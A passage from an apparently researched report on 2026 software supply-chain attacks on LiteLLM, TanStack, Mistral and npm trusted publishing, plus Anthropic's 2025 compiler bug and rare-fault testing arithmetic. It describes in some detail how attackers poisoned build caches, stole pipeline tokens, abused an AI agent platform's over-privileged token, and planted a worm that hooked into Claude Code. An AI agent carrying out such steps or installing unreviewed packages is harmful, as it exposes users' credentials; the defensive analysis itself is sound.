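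The best estimate is therefore about two and a half hours, slightly less than Red Sky Alliance's figure. LiteLLM's notice also tells people to check anything they installed up to 16:00. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the company and PyPI had deleted the files by then, so 16:00 is a cautious limit for users and not a good guide to how long the files were available.

### Who escaped, and who did not

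The March attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the proxy with everything it needs to run. The image's build instructions fixed the exact version of each dependency, so nothing in it came from the new uploads. People who installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub were also unaffected. The attackers had access to a maintainer's GitHub account, which they would have needed to tamper with the source, but LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch.

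One FutureSearch project that used LiteLLM was safe because it excluded recent versions and so stayed on an old one. The MCP server on McMahon's laptop had no such limit, so it was exposed.

FutureSearch is also the downstream victim with the fullest public account. It stated that "the damage to us was minimal, and no user data was leaked." But in the transcript, Claude Code advised McMahon to assume that the attackers had his SSH keys, cloud credentials and several passwords. Both accounts can be true if he replaced those credentials before anyone used them.

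Much larger numbers appeared in August. The security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain appearing in the stolen data does not prove that anyone broke into the company or that it had installed LiteLLM. Corgea (2026), another security company, urges caution with the August figures and points out that the only confirmed malicious packages are still the two March versions.

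### Comparing a package with its source

McMahon asked where he could find the startup file on GitHub, but it did not exist there. GitHub had no entry for version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. An attacker who uploads directly to a registry leaves this kind of mismatch between the registry and GitHub, and anyone can check for it.

The comparison has three steps. The checker downloads the package without installing it, finds the source code from which the maintainers say they built that release, and compares the two sets of files. Projects usually mark the source code for each release with a label called a tag. In a package of plain Python, nearly all the files should be identical, apart from some descriptive files that the build adds. Any other difference needs an explanation. Version 1.82.8 failed at the second step because it had no tag. If the attackers had created a tag for the clean source, it would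 have failed at the third step, because the startup file had no counterpart in the source and the proxy server's code had changed.

LiteLLM later used this method to check whether the attackers had altered any earlier releases. It compared releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source and found that they all matched.

The method worked better here than it would have for XZ Utils, whose release archives normally differed from the repository anyway. Compiled code is harder to check, because the checker has to rebuild the program and get exactly the same file. A missing tag may be innocent, since maintainers sometimes forget to add one. A match shows only that the package came from that source, so the comparison will find nothing if an attacker has also changed the source or led the checker to the wrong repository.

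### October: the genuine pipeline, the wrong source

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM added a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system through which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team soon spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

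The platform needed a GitHub token, a kind of password for programs, to submit its proposals. LiteLLM had given the platform a token that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. On 10 October, an unknown attacker used the master key to get into the platform and took the token. Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed it.

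That evening, the attacker used short jobs in the company's build system to steal two engineers' tokens, then deleted the job records, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker could now act as three people, and so could propose something as one person and approve it as another.

The attacker next set out to change where the release pipeline got its source code. They first proposed this as an ordinary change but could not get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and make the change. LiteLLM's code is in BerriAI/litellm, but from 21 October the pipeline fetched it from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository the attacker controlled. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

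Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the Docker images followed seven minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. Wang writes that LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

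Like 1.82.8, the new version stole credentials whenever Python started. It also tried to copy the provider keys that the proxy stores in its database. The security company Wiz put downloads from PyPI at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

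The official Docker image had been safe in March, but this time it was malicious. Pinning the image's dependencies did not protect users because the attacker had replaced LiteLLM itself. Anyone who downloaded the image under a general label such as "latest" received the malicious build. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

Comparing the package with its source would still have worked if the checker had used the right repository. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the official source for 1.107.0 was clean. The build record accurately named the lookalike repository as the source. A program that accepted only the exact name BerriAI/litellm would therefore have rejected the release, but a person could easily have missed the hyphen in the lookalike's name.

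### Which of the March repairs would have helped

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March, and most of the changes dealt with what had gone wrong then.

| Repair | Against another attack like March's | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing exposed credentials | Makes the stolen ones useless | LiteLLM never revoked the master key exposed in May |
| Separate environments for each pipeline step | Keeps a malicious scanner away from the publishing credentials | The attacker could change the pipeline itself |
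| Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts uploads from a named pipeline and uses short-lived tokens | Removes the long-lived PyPI token | The named pipeline made the upload |
| Signed Docker images | Lets users reject images that LiteLLM did not build | LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Approval from an account tied to one office laptop | Requires more than stolen tokens | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

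FutureSearch argued in March that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the first attack. It would have stopped the attack as it happened, because the attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI. But Trusted Publishers makes PyPI rely on whoever controls the project on GitHub, and the March attackers also had a maintainer's GitHub account. If they had been unable to upload directly, they might have tried what the October attacker did.

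The laptop rule is harder to judge. LiteLLM had relaxed it so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes more often. Wang thinks the rule would not have stopped the attacker, who could have used the owner's token to remove it, although this would have left conspicuous log entries. Those entries might not have helped much, because the attacker had already left some by switching off the repository's protections between 30 and 90 minutes before the release, and nobody at LiteLLM reacted in time.

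Dholakia and Jaff's first principle for LiteLLM's new pipeline was to limit what each package could access. Of the lessons from March, this one mattered most in October, but LiteLLM had applied it too narrowly. The Agent Platform only needed to propose changes, yet its token allowed more. If the token had been limited to proposals, the attacker would have had to persuade an engineer to approve a malicious one, and the attacker's attempt to get one approved failed.

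## TanStack and Mistral AI: malicious releases from the genuine build pipeline

Seven weeks after the March attack on LiteLLM, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. TanStack already used npm's version of Trusted Publishers, the protection that LiteLLM adopted after that attack. The attacker got code to run inside the project's own release job, which had permission to publish, without stealing a password or getting a change accepted into TanStack's source code.

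### Trusted publishing

npm made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains how it works. A maintainer first tells npm which GitHub repository may publish the package, and which workflow file (the list of steps that GitHub's machines carry out for the project). When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Datadog Security Labs describes the settings as a policy on who may publish what, and from where.

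npm's older tokens could last indefinitely, and a thief could use one to publish any of its owner's packages. npm revoked them in December 2025, after a worm (a program that spreads by itself) had gone through the registry. Two months later, The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) argued that universal use of trusted publishing would "almost completely erase the issues surrounding supply-chain attacks". It also warned that developers could still create 90-day tokens that let them publish without a second login check.

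### What a provenance attestation asserts

A package published this way also carries a provenance attestation. In the SLSA format, the attestation is a claim that a specific builder produced a file with a specific hash by running a given workflow from a given repository and branch, with the listed parameters. For the TanStack packages, the builder was a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository was TanStack/router, and the workflow was the release workflow on the main branch.

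The attestation does not certify that the source is free of malicious code or that anyone reviewed it. SLSA (2026) explains in its response to the attack that the attestation also does not show whether the code that ran was the code the maintainers intended to run.

SLSA also grades builds. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance, so someone who publishes an impostor package cannot produce an attestation that names the genuine repository. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's signing key, or influence the environment of a later build. At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at Level 3 they trust the platform. The level is a property of the platform and does not appear in the attestation, so users have to find out separately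 how well the platform isolates its builds.

### How the attacker got into the release job

Tanner Linsley published TanStack's post-mortem on 11 May 2026, the day of the attack, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attack depended on GitHub's cache, which lets a project store the many packages a build downloads after one job and reuse them in the next.

On 10 May the attacker copied TanStack's router repository, gave the copy an unrelated name to keep it out of searches, and added malicious code under the invented author name "claude". The next morning, the attacker proposed the code as a contribution. TanStack's ordinary tests needed a maintainer's approval to run on a newcomer's code, and no maintainer gave it. However, a second job, which measured how a change would affect the library's size, needed no approval. It built the proposed code, which ran the attacker's program and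 put altered files in the cache. By 11:31 UTC the attacker had edited the proposal so that it showed no changes, and closed it.

The person who wrote the measuring job had seen the danger of running outsiders' code, so they put that part in a separate job and meant it to have read-only permissions. But GitHub's permission settings did not cover saving to the cache, and jobs that ran outsiders' code shared a cache with jobs that published releases. The researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of attack in 2024.

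Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the altered files from the cache. The attacker's code ran during the tests, took the job's identity token from the machine's memory, and used it to publish directly to npm. The tests failed, so the job skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code was already publishing the malicious versions. A second merge triggered the same sequence. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), TanStack's advisory, reports 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package, published between about 19:20 and 19:26.

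The malicious program ran on installation and collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, adds that it searched for the credentials of AI tools and hooked itself into Claude Code and the code editor VS Code to survive a restart.

According to the post-mortem, the attack needed all three weaknesses: a job that ran outsiders' code with access to the project's cache, a cache that the release job trusted, and an identity token that other code in the release job could reach. GitHub has apparently fixed the second; trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that since 26 June, GitHub has blocked the direct route by which the attacker's job wrote to the cache.

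### Twenty minutes or thirty

Outsiders discovered the attack, but the post-mortem gives two accounts of who they were. According to its summary, Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity discovered it within 20 minutes. According to its timeline, a researcher with the username carlini opened a public report at about 19:50, which was 30 minutes after the first malicious release and 24 minutes after the last. Kurmi writes that StepSecurity's automated package analysis detected the attack and that TanStack officially credited the company. Kurmi and carlini may have found it independently. Either way, discovery took half an hour at most, far less than the 8 days for postmark-mcp.

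TanStack had no alert of its own. The 19:50 report named 14 of the 42 packages, and the maintainers confirmed the full list at about 21:00, after scanning all 295 packages under their name. They could not withdraw most of the malicious versions because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. The files stayed available for longer because the maintainers had to ask npm's security team to remove them.

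Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, because this made the attack conspicuous. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for several more hours. SLSA points out that both release jobs had failed, so an alert for any package published from a failed job would have caught the attack within minutes.

Comparing the packages with their source would also have worked, as it would have for LiteLLM. One package Kurmi examined had grown from 101 files to 124 and to 3.7 times its previous size. The largest addition was a 2.3-megabyte file outside the two folders the package was supposed to contain.

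### How each victim becomes a supplier

The TanStack packages carried a worm that security companies call Mini Shai-Hulud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the worm had started in April with packages related to the software company SAP. Kurmi attributes the worm to TeamPCP, the group that claimed responsibility for the March attack on LiteLLM.

When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for credentials that can publish packages. It then finds every package the victim maintains and publishes a new version containing a copy of itself. Because these versions appear under the victim's name, the victim's users install them and the worm spreads again. On a developer's computer, the worm uses tokens that skip the second login check, which The Hacker News warned about in February. In a build pipeline, it can exchange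 the job's identity token for a publishing credential, as the attacker did at TanStack.

A worm like this keeps growing only if each infected supplier infects more than one other on average. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 400 machines install a supplier's infected releases before npm removes them, and that one machine in 100 holds credentials for publishing somebody else's packages. Each infected supplier then infects four more, those four infect sixteen, and so on. If npm removed the releases in an eighth of the time, about 50 machines would install them. Each supplier would then infect half a supplier on average, and the worm would die out. Fast removal therefore also protects people who use other suppliers' packages.

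A later version of the worm had a much better starting point in keyv, a JavaScript library with roughly 127 million downloads a week. Someone took over the GitHub account behind the library on 4 August. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the worm reached more than 1,280 packages within hours. It explains that build machines suit a worm particularly well because they install many transitive dependencies and often hold publishing tokens.

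### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

In May, the worm reached Mistral AI, a French language-model company, about three and a half hours after the first malicious TanStack release. Mistral publishes client libraries that other companies' programs use to send requests to its models. Mistral (2026) found that an affected developer's device was involved and that the company's wider infrastructure was not affected.

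The worm published nine malicious versions across three of Mistral's npm packages. CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7*, an advisory on these packages, lists the malicious versions as available from 22:45 on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May. They did not work, because the code meant to start the malicious program used the wrong file name.

The Python library was more dangerous. Version 2.4.6 of mistralai appeared on PyPI shortly after midnight and stayed there for about three hours. On Linux, any program that loaded this version also started a hidden process that collected credentials.

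This version was uploaded without going through Mistral's build pipeline, which used trusted publishing. According to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026), the repository had no tag, commit or release run for 2.4.6. This makes the attack more like the March attack on LiteLLM than the one on TanStack. Mistral had set up the safer way to publish, but PyPI must still have accepted some other credential. Trusted publishing offers little protection against stolen tokens if a project still has working tokens.

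LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral's models but was not affected, because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the client library.

LiteLLM's notice gives a total of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. Besides mistralai, the only PyPI package on Kurmi's list is version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, a package from the company Guardrails AI that developers use to check a language model's inputs and outputs. The list also includes an agent toolkit from the automation company UiPath and three packages whose names mark them as MCP servers.

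Some victims published no package. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the TanStack attack reached it on 11 May. The security company Mandiant began investigating on 1 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

### Did provenance fail?

Kurmi described Mini Shai-Hulud as the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations, and wrote that the attestations were valid at SLSA Build Level 3. Several other reports made the same claim. If it were true, SLSA's highest build level would not have hindered the attack.

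SLSA agrees that valid provenance did not protect TanStack's users, but disputes that the builds met Level 3. The signatures were valid, and the attestations named the correct builder, repository and workflow. But npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and these builds violated all three of Level 3's isolation requirements. An earlier job planted files in the release job's cache, the release job exposed its signing identity, and the attacker's code carried over from one job to the next. SLSA says a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack route.

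Kurmi agrees with SLSA that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. They disagree only about whether the packages deserved the label "Level 3", and SLSA is right that they did not. A user could still have mistaken them for Level 3 packages, because an attestation signed by malicious code inside the job looks exactly like an ordinary one. SLSA concedes that a policy requiring the expected builder would have accepted the TanStack packages.

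Level 3 would not have solved everything either. On GitHub, a project can move towards it by using a shared release workflow maintained by somebody else, but users then have to trust that maintainer. SLSA also does not cover whether a project lets outsiders' code run in a dangerous setting. According to SLSA, attackers have used the same misconfiguration to steal publishing credentials, which they could do without interfering with a build.

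According to Kurmi, the malicious code wrote the TanStack attestations itself and used the stolen identity token to get them signed. The token tied the signature to TanStack's repository, so the attacker could not have made it point to another project's. But no independent part of the build platform monitored the build and reported on it, as Level 3 is meant to ensure. It is therefore also a little generous to call the attestations a truthful record made by the platform.

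Attacks later in 2026 are better evidence of what provenance can and cannot do. On 1 June, an attacker took 72 seconds to publish malicious versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm checked the name of the workflow file but accepted the file from any branch of the repository. The attacker used a throwaway branch, bypassing the protections on the main one. The provenance recorded which branch was used, but nobody checked that record.

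In September, an attacker with access to a maintainer's account released a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that this version was the current one on npm for about 36 minutes and that its attestation correctly named the attacker's commit. The malicious code ran when someone started the server, not when they installed it, so a control that only blocks installation scripts would not have stopped it.

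| Attack in 2026 | What the attacker controlled | What the attestation named | What could have exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Files in the release job's cache | The expected repository, workflow and branch | A builder with Level 3 isolation, or an alert for packages from failed jobs |
| Red Hat, June | A throwaway branch | The expected repository but an unexpected branch | Accepting releases only from the main branch |
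| keyv, August | A maintainer's GitHub account | The expected repository and workflow | Nothing in the attestation |
| dforge-mcp, September | A maintainer's account | The expected repository and the attacker's commit | An alert for changes to the release workflow |
| LiteLLM, October | The pipeline's source setting | A lookalike repository | Accepting only the exact repository name |

Provenance would have exposed the Red Hat and LiteLLM attacks to a user who knew which branch or repository to expect. It could not have exposed the keyv attack, because the attacker used the real account, repository and workflow. SC Media's commentary concludes that people had adopted a control that verifies custody and then treated it as if it verified intent. That is a fair criticism of how people used provenance, and SLSA makes a similar point about signatures.

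SLSA's Source Track is meant to counter attacks like the one on keyv. It records how a change got into the repository, including whether the project's review requirements were met and which identities took part. A user could then reject a release that contains unreviewed changes. This should work for large projects, but many libraries have only one maintainer and nobody else to review the changes. A policy requiring a second reviewer would reject legitimate releases of those libraries too.

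Linsley criticizes trusted publishing itself because, once a project has set it up, no person reviews each release and any code that runs in the workflow can obtain permission to publish. He suggests either going back to tokens, but with short lifetimes and manual review, or having the registry check which workflow step is publishing. Manual review would probably have stopped the TanStack releases, since no maintainer was trying to publish 84 versions that evening. It did not stop the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker approved the release with a second stolen token.

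### The October flaw in npm's trusted publishing

All of these attackers needed a way into a project's pipeline or accounts. In October, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker publish some packages without getting into either.

npm had identified each trusted repository by its name. A name on GitHub can become free when a maintainer renames, transfers or deletes a repository, and somebody else can then register it. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number that never passes to anyone else, and it included this number in the identity token, but npm did not check it. The new owner of an abandoned name could therefore publish the package that still trusted it. As Help Net Security notes, the malicious release would carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, and in this case the repository's name would be the one users expected.

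Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own packages and repositories. It also counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That is an average of several hundred each, so most were fairly obscure. GitHub already retired the names of some popular repositories, but Bloom says it counted only packages whose names somebody could still claim.

Bloom argues that AI agents make such obscure packages more dangerous because agents install software without anyone reviewing it. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom estimates agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. The first figure fits Bloom's other data, which show three agents per computer and 0.3 to 1.2 installations per agent each day. Bloom also says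 it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. An attacker could have taken over that package, but Bloom does not know whether anyone ever exploited the flaw.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later, but GitHub did not announce a fix until 2 October. Bloom says GitHub left six messages unanswered in between. A newly created trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it, and the first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether this also covers settings that projects had used before the change.

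## A compiler bug in Claude's servers: an honest fault with a rare trigger

In late August 2025, some of the servers that run Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to lose the model's most probable next word. The cause was a bug, not an attack. It was in XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for Google's TPUs (chips built for machine learning), and had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic was using the genuine compiler from its real supplier, so checking signatures or provenance would have found nothing wrong.

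Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this bug and two others that overlapped with it. A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A configuration error on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Neither involved the compiler, but all three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates, which made users' complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic the compiler bug affected.

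### How the next word gets picked

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate code called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the sampler could pick any token, it would sometimes pick one of the many unsuitable ones. Claude's sampler therefore uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and excludes the rest. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the sampler should always pick the most probable token.

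Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97% and "the" 2%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 1%. With a threshold of 0.99, the sampler considers only "Paris" and "the". If "Paris" is missing from the list, the sampler chooses a worse word from what is left, even though the model's probabilities were correct.

Ranking a whole vocabulary takes time, especially as Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more. TPUs are also much better at multiplying matrices than at the comparisons that ranking requires. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022) calculated in *TPU-KNN* that, in a typical search for similar items, one generation of TPU can run only four ordinary instructions per score before they slow the search, which is too few for an exact ranking. They designed a faster method, and Anthropic used the resulting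 operation, approximate top-k, to find the most probable tokens.

Approximate top-k divides the candidate tokens into bins, keeps the best one from each bin and ranks only those. If two of the k best candidates are in the same bin, it drops the lower-ranked one. Chern and colleagues estimate the share of the k best that survives as ((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1), where L is the number of bins. With k = 50 and L = 1,000, that is about 95%. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because it counts both candidates in a shared bin as lost. The best candidate always survives, since it beats everything else in its bin. A correct run can therefore lose only lower-ranked tokens, which make little difference to the answer.

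The compiler bug removed this guarantee. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

### A workaround that hid a second fault

Anthropic's engineers had already found in December 2024 that the most probable token occasionally disappeared on TPUs when the temperature was zero, and they had added a workaround for that case.

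They later traced the problem to numerical precision. The models compute token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that processes them is designed for 32-bit numbers, so by default the compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token therefore used different levels of precision. In a simplified example, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4012, and the next looks for a token with at least that probability. But the second step has the same number rounded to 0.4004, so it excludes the most probable token.

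This was expected behaviour of a compiler setting, not a bug in the compiler. By 11 August 2025 the engineers had a small program that reproduced it, and on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) they deployed a rewritten sampler that fixed the mismatch. They removed the December workaround at the same time, because they believed they had fixed the problem that made it necessary.

The decision was reasonable, since their explanation was correct and accounted for what they had seen in December. However, the workaround had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k, which produced the same symptom for a different reason.

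Anthropic confirmed the fault in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that matched the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change anyway. The fault did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

### Why testing and debugging were difficult

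The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. This is probably partly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.

The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and whether debugging tools were on. Compilers like XLA combine and rearrange neighbouring operations, so adding a step to inspect a value may change the machine code and make the fault disappear. Anthropic eventually produced a short program that showed the error on a TPU. The same program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so testing the code on a laptop would not have revealed the fault.

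Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and deployed first to a small "canary" group. None of these checks caught the bug. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. If a benchmark marks only the final answer, an odd word that the model corrects in the next sentence doesn't lower the score.

Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and a fault ruins 1% of its answers (the numbers are invented). Its score will fall by 0.8 percentage points on average. But chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points in either direction, so a single result can't reveal the fault.

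User complaints prompted the investigation, but privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a separate test system may not have the same batch sizes and settings that users get.

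To repair the sampler, Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other calculations to 32 bits. The exact operation had once been far too slow, but during the investigation the engineers found that the slowdown was now minor. These changes avoided the compiler bug but didn't fix it. Anthropic was still working with Google's XLA team on a fix when it published the post-mortem, and until the bug was fixed, anyone else using the approximate operation on TPUs may have been exposed.

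### Similar faults in other serving software

Other companies run models on open-source serving software, which has had many faults of this kind. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 "silent errors" from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular such programs. In a silent error, the server returns a lower-quality answer without reporting a problem.

The study covered the 70 errors that developers had already resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked sensible but scored worse on benchmarks. About 31% of the causes were in the serving engine, 26% in how the developers had defined or configured the model, and 24% in kernels, the specialized routines that run on the chip. The remaining 19% came from limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic, much like Anthropic's problem in December 2024.

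One of the errors affected Gemma 3, a Google model, when it ran on vLLM. Asked for the total cost of a food order, the model answered $29 on a trusted reference program and $100 on vLLM, where it counted the $15 for sandwiches three times. Although its accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was misusing sliding-window attention, a technique that restricts parts of the model to the most recent text. The fault occurred often, but it took a long time to diagnose because the answers looked plausible and the cause was deep in the software.

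In about half of the resolved cases, developers had compared the suspect program with another one. EKKA automates this by giving the suspect program and a trusted one the same input and looking for the first component whose intermediate results diverge. Rounding normally causes small differences, so EKKA measures how far each program's low-precision result is from a high-precision one, then divides the suspect's error by the trusted program's. A ratio near one suggests ordinary rounding, while a lasting jump suggests a faulty component. EKKA identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of its test cases, for about $30 each, and diagnosed four new errors that the developers then confirmed.

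EKKA might have struggled with the XLA bug, because it has to record intermediate values while the fault is occurring, and doing so could make the bug disappear. Gu and colleagues' figures cover only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't show how often silent errors happen. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 929 bugs from five of these engines and sorts their causes into 28 types.

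### The arithmetic of rare faults

Software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the day someone writes it. For a given input and internal state, a program is either always right or always wrong. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that failures still look random because the inputs arrive more or less at random. A fault therefore has some probability p of causing a failure in any one run.

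If a fault appears in each run with probability p and the runs are independent, n test runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so testing finds the fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears once in a million runs, 100,000 tests have only a 9.5% chance of finding it. But a service that handles ten million requests a day will produce about ten failures a day.

| Chance of failure per run | Chance that 100,000 tests find it | At ten million runs a day |
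|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 failures a day |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 10 failures a day |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | One failure every 100 days |
| 1 in 2^64 | About 5 in a million billion | One failure every 5 billion years |

The same formula shows how much testers can conclude from tests with no failures. If p were 3/n, they would have only about a 5% chance of seeing n runs without a failure. After n clean runs, they can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 3/n. For 100,000 clean runs, that limit is 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 300 failures a day in the service above.

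*What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) quotes a rule of thumb from the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood that after n hours without a failure, there is about a 50% chance of one in the next n hours. The rule follows from assuming at the start that every value of p is equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next n will also be clean is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half. Someone who knows more about the program can start from a better assumption, but testing alone does not justify much more confidence than this.

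All of these results assume that the tests resemble real use. If testers always use a batch size at which the XLA fault never occurs, p is zero in their tests, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the fault.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of problem. Suppose a hostile supplier writes code that misbehaves only when a 64-bit number in the input equals a value he has chosen. There are 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion, so a tester trying a billion random inputs per second would need almost 600 years on average to hit the right one. The supplier knows the number, so he can trigger the fault on his first attempt.

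An honest bug can also have a trigger this narrow. But accidental faults often occur at special values, such as zero or the largest number a program can store, and testers know to try those. An attacker can choose an ordinary number that testers have no reason to try. Someone reading the code may still notice a comparison with an unexplained number, whereas nobody could have found the secret key behind the XZ Utils backdoor by reading its code.

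### Adams and the 5,000-year faults

Edward Adams of IBM published the classic evidence on rare faults in 1984. He examined several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. Jones notes that the study is one of the few to include usage data, which IBM had because it charged customers by machine usage. Without that data, researchers can't tell whether a fault is rare or the program is just rarely used.

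*Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces the figures, grouping the faults by how long one user would have to run the software, on average, before meeting each one. For the rarest class, that average was 5,000 years. About a third of the faults were in this class, with the share ranging from 31% to 34% across the nine products. IBM could see such faults only because it had so many customers. With 5,000 machines in use, a 5,000-year fault will show up somewhere about once a year.

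The two rarest classes together accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would experience. The two most common classes accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should imitate ordinary use, which they calculate is about 20 times as effective at increasing the time between failures as trying to cover every path through the program. They were promoting a development method that relied on this kind of testing, but their reasoning follows from the data. If the aim is to spare ordinary users from accidents, it makes sense to concentrate on the few faults that cause most of the trouble. There is also a risk in repairing the rest, because Adams found that most failures had come from an attempt to fix an earlier one. (Anthropic's August rewrite was slightly different, in that it uncovered an old fault.)

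This advice is less useful against an attacker. Tests that imitate ordinary use will miss most rare faults, and an attacker can search for those faults deliberately. The XLA bug would have been of little use to an attacker, who could not easily control the batch size and would gain little from a wrong word. But outsiders can easily trigger some other honest bugs whenever they like, as the section on ClawHub describes.

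### How much testing would be enough

In a 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement for such software is a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If a tester runs one copy, the average time to a failure is then ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take longer.

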